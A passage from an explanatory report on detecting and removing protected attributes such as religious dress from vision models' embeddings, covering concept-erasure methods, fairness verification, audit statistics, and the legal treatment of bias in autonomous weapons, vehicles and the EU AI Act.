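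After an attribute is erased from a model's embeddings of real photographs, a nonlinear classifier can still recover it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used LEACE to erase labelled attributes, such as high cheekbones, from four vision models' embeddings of celebrity photographs. On the data used for the erasure, a linear probe had an AUC of exactly 0.5, no better than guessing. On new photographs, linear probes reached about 0.54 to 0.55, and a small neural network reached 0.86 to 0.90. An engineer could therefore truthfully report that a linear probe had failed, even though the later layers of a perception system, which are usually nonlinear, might still be able to use nearly all the information.

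### When removal makes a fair model unfair

Probes can mislead even when the attribute is easy to read. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) studied text models whose task was correlated with the attribute. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a probe can rely on task features as well as the attribute's features, even if the latter would give perfect accuracy. Training favours a wider gap between the groups' scores, and using both kinds of feature can widen it. A probe's success may therefore come partly from something other than the attribute. If an engineer removes whatever the probe relied on, a later probe may fail even though some of the attribute remains.

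The removal can also introduce discrimination. Suppose that a car's detector uses only the first number in an embedding, which measures how much something looks like a person, and registers a pedestrian when it is above 0. The second number is 1 for a headscarf and −1 otherwise. Only people wear headscarves, so the two are correlated, and a headscarf probe learns the weights (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). One step of INLP has this effect on two women who look equally like people:

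| | Before | After | Detected after removal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| With headscarf | (0.5, 1) | (−0.16, 0.12) | No |
| Without headscarf | (0.5, −1) | (0.8, −0.6) | Yes |

Trying to make the detector ignore headscarves caused it to start using them. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, projection likewise made classifiers that hadn't used an attribute either start using it or become less accurate. As the attribute's correlation with the task increased, repeated projection removed more of the useful information, until the classifier did no better than chance.

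This is also a problem for amnesic probing, because the car's output changes after the removal even though the original detector didn't use headscarves. The controls might not reveal the mistake. Removing a random direction from a long embedding would probably do little damage, and giving back the headscarf label would let a retrained detector correct its scores. Both results would wrongly suggest that the detector had relied on headscarves. A counterfactual test on pictures would be a useful check because it leaves the model intact.

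### Erasing nonlinear information

Newer methods are designed to defeat nonlinear classifiers too. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) removes dimensions from an embedding, and reports that gender becomes steadily harder to recover from word embeddings as fewer dimensions remain. In some settings, probes did little better than guessing. But the discarded dimensions may also have held useful information. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) measures this loss as erasure progresses. The loss was smaller for more capable models, whose embeddings kept the attribute more separate from other information.

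*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) criticises earlier nonlinear methods for their limited guarantees. Its method trains an encoder to produce a new embedding that is independent of the attribute but still lets a decoder reconstruct the original when also given the attribute. If the new embedding were independent, no classifier could recover the attribute from it alone. Training on finite data may only approximate independence, so an auditor should still test the new embedding with fresh probes.

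Even perfect erasure has a limit, as He and colleagues proved. In the earlier garment example, 89% of the people wearing the garment in the training data were threats, compared with 18% of everyone else. Suppose an erased model's scores are distributed identically for wearers and non-wearers but still help to identify threats. If the scores depended only on whether someone is a threat, wearers would score higher on average. So among people who are equally threatening, the scores of wearers and non-wearers must be distributed differently. Someone who knew which people were threats could then use the scores to learn something about who wore the garment.

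### Switching off individual features

An engineer can also look for the parts of a model that carry an attribute, instead of editing the whole embedding. Marks, Rager and colleagues' *Sparse feature circuits* (2024) describes finding and editing interpretable features in language models. A common tool is a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as blonde hair, and the engineer can set that feature to zero.

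*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) tested this on CLIP, the model behind the block-packing robot. In celebrity photographs, suppressing selected features separated the unwanted attribute from the wanted one more cleanly at every layer. In pictures of birds against land or water, it helped at many layers but not all. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports record results on two sets of face images for using this approach to reduce bias in vision-language models.

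In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) studied larger parts called attention heads, which move information between patches. They used CLIP to assign one of 42 occupations to each of 25,416 photographs. It labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors. They then replaced the output of four "gender" heads, out of 384, with its average over all the images. The share of female doctors labelled as nurses fell to 55.3%, and the share correctly labelled as doctors rose from 13.4% to 29.6%. Disabling random heads from the same layers had no comparable effect on gender bias overall.

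This is good evidence that CLIP used gender, but disabling the heads didn't make it neutral. Overall gender bias fell by only about 5%, and accuracy on nurses dropped by 5.4 percentage points. Yasser and colleagues also chose the heads partly by their effect on the same images, which may exaggerate the improvement. Age was harder to locate. CLIP recognised 89.3% of young guards but only 44.8% of older ones, and disabling the three heads most associated with age didn't improve its accuracy on older guards. If a model spreads information about religious dress as widely, disabling a "headscarf feature" could leave most of that information in place.

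### Can later layers rebuild the attribute?

In principle, later layers can recover the group even when a linear test does not detect it in the embedding. In the four-point example, a later layer could do this by approximating the product of the two numbers. Ravfogel and colleagues avoided this by erasing the attribute just before a network's last, linear layer and retraining only that layer. If the engineer erases it earlier, more nonlinear layers could recombine what remains.

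Belrose and colleagues proposed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer in turn, and tested it on language models. It removes any difference in means that reappears between layers. However, each layer could still pass on nonlinear information that LEACE does not remove.

Information can also spread beyond the place where an engineer tries to remove it. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied image classifiers that relied on a misleading cue, such as the water behind a bird. At each layer, they replaced the internal values at the cue's location with values from a matching picture without the cue. In the early layers, this largely reversed the cue's effect on the output. In about nine out of ten cases, the replacement stopped working at a later layer, typically 57% to 66% of the way through the network.

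By the same logic, blanking out the part of a late layer that corresponds to a headscarf might have little effect. But Wang and Lu made edits only at the cue's location, so their experiment doesn't show that later layers would rebuild an attribute after LEACE edited the whole embedding. To test that, an engineer could erase the attribute at one layer and train new probes on each layer after it.

### The cost of erasure, and people in unfamiliar dress

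Erasing an attribute harms task performance most when the attribute is strongly correlated with the task. A study by He and colleagues showed this with 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. A collapsed lung was present in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

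LEACE reduced the AUC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs from 0.91 to 0.73. A small neural network lost only about 0.02, because it could use information that LEACE had left behind. The linear classifier's losses fell mainly on the patients with tubes:

| AUC for detecting a collapsed lung | Before erasure | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest tube | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Without a chest tube | 0.89 | 0.81 |

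Most patients with tubes had a collapsed lung, so equalising the two groups' average scores meant underestimating how likely these patients were to have one. An alternative method from He and colleagues equalised the means separately among images with and without a collapsed lung, and the linear classifier's AUC then fell only to 0.87. Neither method hid the tube well, since classifiers could still detect it among patients with the same diagnosis with an AUC of about 0.77, compared with 0.87 before erasure. Another published method, which subtracts the overall difference between the groups, made the tube easier for a neural network to detect than in the original embeddings.

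A pedestrian detector could miss people in robes for a similar reason. It has to distinguish people from lamp posts and empty road, and only people wear robes. If an engineer fitted LEACE to every region of the street images, people in robes would end up with the same average "person" score as everything else, including the road, and many could fall below a linear detector's threshold. Fitting the eraser only to regions that contain people should avoid this, because people in robes would then get the same average score as other people. This might also help if the detector had learned to treat a robe as evidence that a region doesn't contain a person.

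None of these experiments tested a pedestrian detector or religious dress, so the size of the danger is unknown. Measuring it and fitting the eraser would both require images with labelled clothing. Dehdashtian and colleagues list dozens of image collections used to study bias, but clothing is the attribute in only two, both for recognising the same person across cameras. A small collection might not be enough. In the X-ray study, the alternative method estimated one direction in a 768-number embedding from about 100 images showing a tube but no collapsed lung, and its protection was weaker for new images from that group. An engineer who erases a garment should therefore measure how often the detector misses people wearing it, both before and after the erasure, on images not used to fit the eraser.

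## What does the law require?

Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime whatever the motive, so using a weapon to kill them for their religion or ethnicity is already unlawful. The law is less clear about a weapon that makes more mistakes about one group, or that treats some lawful targets worse than others. Discrimination law is broader outside war, but legislators wrote little of it with perception systems in mind.

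### Three rules for every attack

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, rests largely on the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their later protocols. Additional Protocol I, from 1977, contains the main rules for attacks. SIPRI's 2025 report, which drew on interviews and a workshop with 15 experts, examines how a biased system could lead an attacker to break those rules.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from fighters and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct attacks only at military targets. It also protects fighters who are wounded or surrendering. The workshop considered a loitering munition that would spare anyone who held both arms above their head. Several participants objected that people surrender differently in different cultures, and that training data contain few examples because surrenders are rare. The experts broadly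 agreed that a weapon that couldn't recognise local ways of surrendering could not lawfully be used against people.

The principle of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. An attacker who relies on a model to count civilians may misjudge this balance if the model misses some of them. SIPRI cites estimates that people with disabilities make up about 16% of a population in peacetime and up to 30% during a conflict. If 1,000 people live near a target and the model misses half of those with disabilities, it would overlook about 80 people in peacetime and up to 150 during a conflict. That error alone would not make the attack unlawful, because legality depends on what the attacker could reasonably have foreseen.

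The principle of precautions requires constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military and to minimise civilian harm.

The experts disagreed about how specific a target profile has to be. Some thought a very general profile conflicts with the duty to assess each target in context, while others thought the law leaves armed forces broad discretion. SIPRI argues that this discretion is limited, and that an unreasonable criterion may be unlawful if it causes foreseeable, systematic errors. A profile based on a garment that 60% of a town wears would be very hard to defend by that standard.

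Other bodies of law cover the most extreme cases. Killing members of an ethnic or religious group is genocide if the killers intend to destroy the group, in whole or in part. Persecution of such a group can be a crime against humanity even without that intent.

### The dispute over adverse distinction

Adverse distinction is the law of war's term for discrimination on grounds such as race, colour, religion or sex. The law clearly prohibits it against people in the power of a party to the conflict. A camp commander who withheld food from some prisoners of war because of their sexual orientation would violate this prohibition directly. Serving every prisoner the same meal, whatever their religion's dietary rules, could violate it indirectly.

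Whether the prohibition on adverse distinction also governs targeting is disputed. The main argument against is that the treaties include it in rules about people such as the wounded, prisoners and civilians under a party's control, while the part of Additional Protocol I on methods of warfare doesn't mention it. The main argument in favour is that the Red Cross's study of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states, found that the prohibition covers the application of humanitarian law generally, which includes the rules on targeting. SIPRI also cites French and Canadian military manuals that recognise the prohibition, though two manuals from around 2000 are weak evidence of what most governments believe today.

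The dispute makes little difference when a weapon attacks civilians, but it could matter in other cases:

| Case | Under the three rules for attacks | If adverse distinction also applies |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon attacks civilians because of their religion | Unlawful | Unlawful for a second reason |
| A weapon attacks enemy fighters from one ethnic group and spares the others | Probably lawful | Probably unlawful |
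| A commander requires less evidence to attack men than women | Unlawful if the evidence for attacking men is inadequate | May be unlawful even if the evidence is adequate |
| A model overlooks a minority when counting civilians | May be unlawful, depending on what the attacker could have foreseen | May also be unlawful discrimination |

Armies could still treat fighters and civilians differently if the prohibition applied to targeting. SIPRI borrows four conditions from human rights law for a distinction to be unlawful. It must disadvantage someone, the person must be in a relevantly similar position to those treated better, the difference must rest on an identifiable characteristic such as race or age, and it must lack an objective and reasonable justification. An army can justify attacking someone because they are a fighter, but not because they belong to a particular ethnic group.

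### Could reducing bias be a legal duty?

SIPRI argues that a biased targeting system may be unlawful even if the prohibition on adverse distinction does not apply to targeting. The duty to take precautions begins before an attack and covers planning. SIPRI extends this duty to system design, which would require developers and armed forces to choose representative data and sensible proxies. For example, a military that trained a model only on pictures from Western media might fail to meet the duty.

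Breaching this duty doesn't require intent, unlike breaching the ban on attacking civilians. A military may have broken the law if it could have foreseen that its system would mistake members of a minority for fighters but negligently failed to check. A user who acts on a biased recommendation without trying to verify it may also breach the duty of precaution. Bruun and Bo conclude that reducing bias may be a legal requirement.

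The most debatable claim is that the duties that apply to planning an attack extend to collecting training data. The law requires only feasible precautions, and lawyers disagree about how much care states must take to ensure respect for it. SIPRI itself recommends that governments spell out what they think the law requires, which suggests the duty is not yet well defined. But audits make some failures easier to foresee. Several studies have found that pedestrian detectors miss children more often than adults, so a military that uses a similar detector to count civilians can't easily claim that the problem was unforeseeable.

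### Reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States and Türkiye, among others, have not joined the protocol, though the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

The article does not mention bias. A reviewer would have to consider bias that made the weapon incapable of distinguishing civilians from fighters, but might not see a smaller gap in accuracy between groups as relevant. The dispute over adverse distinction therefore affects reviews too. If the prohibition applies to targeting, a reviewer must ask both whether the weapon is accurate enough and whether it discriminates against any group.

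SIPRI says reviews could check whether the training data represent the people in the area where the weapon will operate, and test for discriminatory outputs. It does not describe these checks as established practice. States rarely publish their reviews, so outsiders generally can't tell whether anyone ran them.

Reviewers may also lack the information they need. Private companies build many of the models that military systems depend on and may treat the training data as a trade secret. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to its training data, but it is unclear how many governments share that view.

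A trained model can also change after its review. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of talks in Geneva, records a disagreement about this. Pakistan welcomed a clause requiring a further review when a modification affected how a weapon identified or selected targets, and said this mattered more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon. Russia wanted to delete the clause because it thought the ordinary duty to review already covered such changes. If Russia is right, retraining a model could require a new review even without the clause, but the clause would make that duty harder to overlook.

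### How the wording changed in Geneva

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. A group of government experts must adopt its reports by consensus, so one government can block a phrase.

In 2021, some delegations objected to wording that named gender and race. By 2023, the usual phrase was "unintended bias", which names no group. The phrase also appears in a political declaration on military AI that the United States launched that year outside the talks. In March 2024, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, Panama and Uruguay submitted a working paper on bias in autonomous weapons, warning that systems based on data reproduce existing inequalities. Ireland also called for any future rules to include positive obligations on bias.

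The CCW GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 says that states "should" take measures to prevent and mitigate "unintended bias, including bias in data sets", as much as possible. A separate line covers automation bias. This wording is weak because "should" is advisory, "as much as possible" sets no standard, and the draft does not require any testing by group. The word "unintended" also leaves out cases where a government deliberately puts ethnicity in a target profile, which only the general rules on attacks would cover.

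Under another measure in the same draft, states should restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects". This might do more to prevent discrimination because, read literally, it would keep such weapons from selecting people at all. However, it too is only advisory.

In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, Stop Killer Robots asked governments to delete words that separated the section on bias and weapons reviews from states' legal obligations. It wanted the measures in that section to become binding. During the final session, which ended on 4 September, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to keep the references to bias.

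The chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September 2026. According to the UN transcript, he went through the main changes paragraph by paragraph and mentioned no changes to the two paragraphs on bias. Armenia welcomed the draft's safeguards on bias the same day. The wording on bias therefore probably remains in the final report, which the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

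Delegates officially adopted the report by consensus on 4 September, the chair later recalled in a United Nations transcript, but they had to stop the clock that evening to finish. Nearly 130 countries agreed to it, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said before the adoption that the text created no new legal obligations. It also said that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data. This position protects commercial and military secrets, but it would make it difficult for other governments to check whether a state had reduced bias in its data.

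Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the adopted text did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. On 21 November, governments agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to write them, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding.

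### A ban, a treaty or existing law

Stop Killer Robots told the September session that the response to algorithmic bias must include a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The Red Cross has recommended such a ban since 2021, for broader legal and ethical reasons. The argument from bias is that a weapon selecting people who are not in uniform has to rely on appearance and behaviour, and that no test can cover every place where a military might use it. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted favoured a similar limit, allowing autonomous weapons to attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks. They also advised against using the weapons in populated areas.

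A ban of this kind would be simpler to apply than a rule about acceptable error rates, because nobody would have to measure bias against people the weapon may not select. But it would forbid attacks on uniformed soldiers far from any civilian, where mistakes about ethnicity or religion may be unlikely. It also would not remove bias from systems that recommend targets to a human or estimate how many civilians are nearby.

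The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. At the September session, the United States said that several paragraphs misstated the law or went beyond the group's mandate. It objected to a new prohibition on weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit, saying that existing prohibitions already covered such weapons. Russia rejected a paragraph on investigating incidents, calling it interference in states' internal affairs. Türkiye does not want the group's work to lead to a treaty.

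Their argument has some force, because a new rule that repeats an old one badly could create doubt about what the old one means. It is less persuasive for bias, since states have not agreed whether the old rules prohibit discrimination in targeting. A state that prefers existing law can still recognise the problem. Since 2022, British defence policy has described discriminatory outcomes from biased algorithms or skewed data as a particular concern.

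The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 of January 2023, requires the use of AI in these weapons to be consistent with the department's ethical principles, one of which is to take "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias". It does not set a maximum difference in error rates or list groups that testers must compare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that rejected diversity, equity and inclusion and barred the department from using models with ideological "tuning". Checking whether a weapon misidentifies one group more often than others is a test of accuracy and involves no such tuning. Still, officials might hesitate to order a test that their superiors could mistake for a diversity measure.

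### Could a machine be less biased than a soldier?

Some people argue that autonomous weapons could reduce discrimination. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that robots might eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot feels no anger or desire for revenge, and it can hold its fire because it doesn't need to protect itself. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which 17% agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents.

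The survey is good evidence that soldiers can be prejudiced against the people around them, but it doesn't show that a machine would do better. A machine trained on records of soldiers' past decisions can learn the same prejudice without feeling any hatred.

A machine has one advantage over a soldier in that engineers can test it on thousands of pairs of pictures before anyone uses it and correct the faults they find. Nobody can do this with a soldier, who might also behave differently in a test. However, soldiers differ from one another, and one may refuse an order that another would obey, whereas 1,000 drones running the same model all have the same bias.

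Finding out whether machines are less biased than soldiers would require comparing them in the same situations and counting errors separately for each ethnic or religious group. Armies seldom know how often their soldiers misidentify people, let alone how the errors vary by group. For now, Arkin's argument is a good reason to test such machines, but it isn't evidence that any existing weapon is less biased than a soldier.

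### The European Union's AI Act

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has banned the sale or use in the EU of systems that categorise individuals from their biometric data to infer their race, religious beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. The Act exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets and some sorting of biometric data by law enforcement. A camera that raised an alarm whenever a face looked Uyghur would almost certainly be illegal.

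The EU's ban on inferring religion from biometric data may not apply to a machine that looks for a headscarf. Biometric data concern a person's body or behaviour, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude sorting people by clothes or accessories, such as scarves and crosses, from biometric categorisation. A security company could therefore argue that its robot detects only a garment, even though a headscarf is a good proxy for religion.

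Other laws might still stop the company. European data protection law restricts the use of data that reveal religious beliefs. Equality law also prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. But the EU-wide rules on religious discrimination cover only employment, although those on racial discrimination cover access to goods and services. So national law largely determines whether a shopping centre's robot may single out women in headscarves.

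The Act also regulates "high-risk" systems, including some used by police and employers. Their developers must examine training data for biases that could affect safety or lead to discrimination, which may require knowing people's ethnicity or religion. The Act as adopted lets developers use such sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must restrict access to this data and delete it after correcting the bias. In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending this permission to the developers and users of other AI systems, and delaying many of the high-risk rules.

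Wider permission would make audits for religious bias easier, but more companies would then hold records of people's religion.

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sold the same drone to a police force and an army, it could have to check the police version's data for bias even if that version only follows people, but not the military version's data, even if that version carries a weapon.

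### Approval rules for vehicles

Cars are also outside most of the Act, because the EU regulates them through separate approval rules. The Commission only has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

Under Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, if a car can't avoid endangering one person or another, its accident-avoidance system may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics such as age or sex. This would prohibit a programmer from telling the car to save the younger person, but it doesn't prevent the car from endangering a child because its detector failed to notice them.

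The American standard for automatic emergency braking, adopted in 2024, comes closer to requiring a test by group. Cars must brake for both adult and child dummies, and in one test the child dummy runs out from behind parked cars. But the standard doesn't limit the difference between miss rates for adults and children, and it has no separate tests for skin tone, wheelchair users or religious dress. A car could pass with both dummies and still miss children more often than adults, because a few runs on a test track can't measure how often a detector fails in traffic.

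The United Nations also develops vehicle regulations, which many countries apply. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks this work, the group responsible for emergency braking met in Tokyo in November 2026 and agreed that testing cars with pedestrians at night was a priority. The group plans for the new requirements to enter into force in September 2028, with transitional periods until 2030 or 2031. It also discussed lighting and the specifications of the pedestrian dummies. The specifications could require several outfits, since clothing affected whether cars braked in the American crash tests, but the account of the meeting doesn't mention comparing groups of people.

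A separate UN group on AI in vehicles has started to consider bias. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that members who reviewed the group's draft catalogue of risks in March asked for amendments on bias. After the July session, GlobalAutoRegs reported that the group's mandate had been extended by a year and that it was due to submit a formal document in June 2027. If the document lists bias as a risk, regulators could use it to justify requiring manufacturers to test for bias, though the listing alone would not require testing.

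## What would show that protected attributes are excluded?

Regulators who require bias tests have to specify what a manufacturer must show. The claim "Our system excludes religion" is too vague to test because it could mean at least five things, and a system could satisfy some but not others.

| Claim | Main evidence | Access the auditor needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule names the attribute | The target profile, the code and a log of phrases that operators type | Documents and code | The model may have learned to use the attribute |
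| No output reports the attribute | The list of outputs and samples of any free-text descriptions | Documents and recorded outputs | The embedding may pass the attribute to later parts |
| Changing the attribute changes decisions by less than a stated margin | Counterfactual tests and staged trials | Permission to run the system on chosen inputs | Garments and settings that nobody tested |
| No proxy does the attribute's work | Selection rates by group among people whom the system should treat alike | The model, its training data and people's actual groups | Other populations, where other proxies may matter |
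| The machine in use runs the tested system | Digital fingerprints of the software and settings | The machine itself | The surroundings may have changed |

A company can easily satisfy the first two claims. A guard robot whose rules and outputs never mention headscarves may still stop women who wear them more often, because its model has learned to associate headscarves with suspicious behavior. Checking these claims is still worthwhile because it would catch features like the Uyghur alarms that Chinese companies advertised.

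Testing the third claim requires a margin set before the test. The developer should show that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because that is easy in a small test. In the invented test of 1,000 pairs of pictures, the confidence interval for how much a headscarf raised the share of women flagged was 1.4 to 4.2 percentage points. The robot would meet a margin of 5 points and fail a margin of 1, but deciding whether it meets a margin of 3 would require more pictures.

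The fourth claim is the hardest to establish, but an auditor doesn't have to guess every proxy in advance. Suppose Muslim and non-Muslim volunteers, none of whom the robot should flag, walk the same route in the same light. If the robot flags the Muslim volunteers clearly more often, it is probably using some feature as a proxy for religion. The auditor then needs access to the model to find out which feature, and evidence about the task to judge whether the decision should depend on it.

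### How many trials it takes

Ruling out a rare mistake takes a great many trials. Suppose a robot wrongly flags each person with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that it makes no mistakes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 mistake-free trials for each group whose rate matters.

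Research test sets are much smaller. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) describes 720 pairs of faces made from one collection of photographs and 632 from another, changing only the person's apparent sex. If a model gave the same answer to both faces in all 720 pairs, the true rate of changed answers could still be as high as 1 in 240.

A robot that meets the standard can also fail the test. If its true error rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has a 78% chance of making at least one mistake in 30,000 trials. An auditor who wants to allow one mistake needs about 47,000 trials and has to decide this in advance, because adding trials until the result looks good weakens the guarantee.

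Testing combinations of attributes and conditions greatly increases the number of trials needed. Six ethnic groups, two sexes, three age bands and four kinds of dress make 144 groups. Three levels of light, three distances and two kinds of weather make 18 conditions. Testing every group in every condition, at 30,000 trials per combination, would take about 78 million trials. Each of the 2,592 results would also carry a risk of up to 5% that a system with an unacceptable error rate had passed by luck. Keeping the combined risk across all the results to 5% would take about 109,000 trials for each result, or about 281 million altogether.

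An auditor could instead mix the conditions in a single set of 30,000 trials, but the bound would then apply only to the average. If 1 trial in 200 took place in heavy rain, and the robot wrongly flagged 1 person in 100 in those trials and nobody in other weather, its average rate would still be an acceptable 1 in 20,000. Simulation can supply millions of trials, but the bound then applies only to simulated people.

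### Why a new city breaks the guarantee

A statistical bound holds only for populations like the one tested. Suppose a drone wrongly selects 1 in 100,000 people in trousers and 1 in 500 people in long robes. In a city where 1% of people wear robes, its overall rate is about 3 in 100,000, well below a bound of 1 in 10,000. In a town where 60% wear them, the same model with the same threshold has a rate of about 120 in 100,000, or 40 times as high. A separate test of people in robes would reveal the problem, but the auditor would have to think of running it.

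GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), a report from a commission on military AI that the Dutch government set up, opens with two Dutch ministers warning about this kind of mismatch between training data and the situation on the ground. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) proposes one answer, which is to verify that a vision-based system is safe and then validate it separately in the environment where it will operate. A taxi company could do this by driving around a new city for months with a human at the wheel, but an army about to enter a town usually can't collect 30,000 trials there first.

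### Proving that an input makes no difference

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including those nobody thought to test. Let *s* be a person's protected attribute and *x* everything else the model receives. Proving that the output can't depend on the attribute means showing that

*f*(*x*, *s*₁) = *f*(*x*, *s*₂)

for every *x* and every pair of values *s*₁ and *s*₂. This is a direct question about tabular data, where the attribute has its own column.

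*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) describes Libra, a tool that attempts such proofs. Its example is a tiny network that approves or refuses credit based on the amount requested and the applicant's age. Libra divides the possible amounts into ranges and works out which answers the network can give in each. If only one answer is possible, age can't matter in that range. Otherwise, Libra works backwards from "approve" and "refuse" to the amounts that could lead to each, and reports bias wherever the two sets overlap. Libra proved that age made no difference for requests up to half the maximum, found that age did matter for requests between 54% and 75% of the maximum, and left the largest requests unresolved.

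The difficulty grows quickly with the size of the network. Each hidden node (a unit between the input and the output) is either on or off, so 4 nodes have 16 possible patterns and 45 nodes have about 35 trillion. Libra groups patterns to avoid checking each one separately. Even so, within 13 hours it covered every possible input for a network with 10 hidden nodes but just under half for one with 45, and perception models are vastly larger.

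Urban and colleagues also found that fair training data does not guarantee a fair model. They trained networks on credit records in which age made no difference to the outcome. For loans above €1,000, the median network still treated people differently by age for 6.7% of all possible inputs.

Later tools handle larger networks, but the results are often discouraging. *FairQuant* (2024) reports the share of possible inputs for which changing the attribute provably changes nothing, so even a partial proof gives a figure. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) cites a test of 25 widely used classifiers in which the verification tool proved 19 unfair and could not decide the other 6. Zhang and Sun instead start with a network that provably ignores the attribute and train it in a way that preserves this property. When they changed only the gender in law students' records, an ordinary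 model changed its prediction for 74% of the students, and theirs for none. The two models were almost equally accurate.

That is an impressive result, but a network that provably ignores the gender column is equivalent to one that never had the column, so it can still rely on proxies. An auditor using Libra can name a proxy, such as a postcode, as the sensitive input, but only if someone already suspects it.

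### Why images are harder

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers. A headscarf changes many of them together, in a way that depends on the fabric, the light and the woman's pose, and no single number records whether she is wearing one. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) explains that writing down a property involving such a feature is often impractical for images, so most research concentrates on proving that small changes to an input don't alter the output. Some larger changes are also easy to define, such as the brightness changes and motion blur covered in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) identifies another obstacle: realistic inputs usually have no precise definition, so researchers often settle for small regions around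 the training examples.

Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, let a generative model define the change instead. Their method, LASSI, uses a generator that can turn a face into a list of numbers *z* and turn the list back into the same face. They averaged the lists for faces with pale skin, subtracted the average for other faces, and called the difference *a*. The versions of a person that count as similar are then

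*z* + *ta*, for every *t* between −*ε* and *ε*,

where *ε* limits how much the skin tone may change. LASSI learns an embedding that keeps these versions close together and calculates a distance that none of them exceeds. It then calculates how far the embedding would have to move before the classifier could change its answer. If that distance is greater, every version gets the same answer. Both calculations rely on random sampling, so the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.

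The classifier predicted whether a celebrity was smiling. With an ordinary embedding, Peychev and colleagues could certify that skin tone made no difference for 0.6% of the test faces. For the rest, the method couldn't rule out that skin tone changed the answer, but it didn't show that it had. With LASSI they could certify 98.0% of the faces, and accuracy fell only from 86.3% to 85.9%.

The certificate depends on how the generator represents paler skin. Peychev and colleagues warn that the generator may leave out versions of a face that a human would consider similar, so a certificate may not hold in the real world. Each certificate also covers only one face, and they tested only 312. A headscarf would be hard to certify this way because a half-present headscarf makes no sense. For hats and glasses, they suggest checking each version separately, which amounts to a counterfactual test.

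### Limiting what anyone could do with an embedding

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, pursued a different guarantee, a limit on how differently any later classifier could treat two groups. FARE sorts people into a fixed number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same representation. By counting how many members of each group fall into each cell, it can bound how well anyone could guess a person's group. If the best possible guess has accuracy *A*, averaged over the two groups, their selection rates can't differ by more than

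2*A* − 1.

If the best guess is right 60% of the time, the gap can't exceed 20 percentage points, even if someone builds the classifier to discriminate. Probes can't provide such a limit.

In one test on health records, with age as the protected attribute, the measured gap was 26.2 points and the certified limit, at 95% confidence, was 39.1. The limit held for 24 other classifiers, half of which Jovanović and colleagues had trained to be as unfair as possible. But a guarantee that permits a gap of 39 points would hardly reassure people whom a weapon might select. FARE is designed for tabular data, and sorting images into a few cells would probably discard much of the detail a perception system needs.

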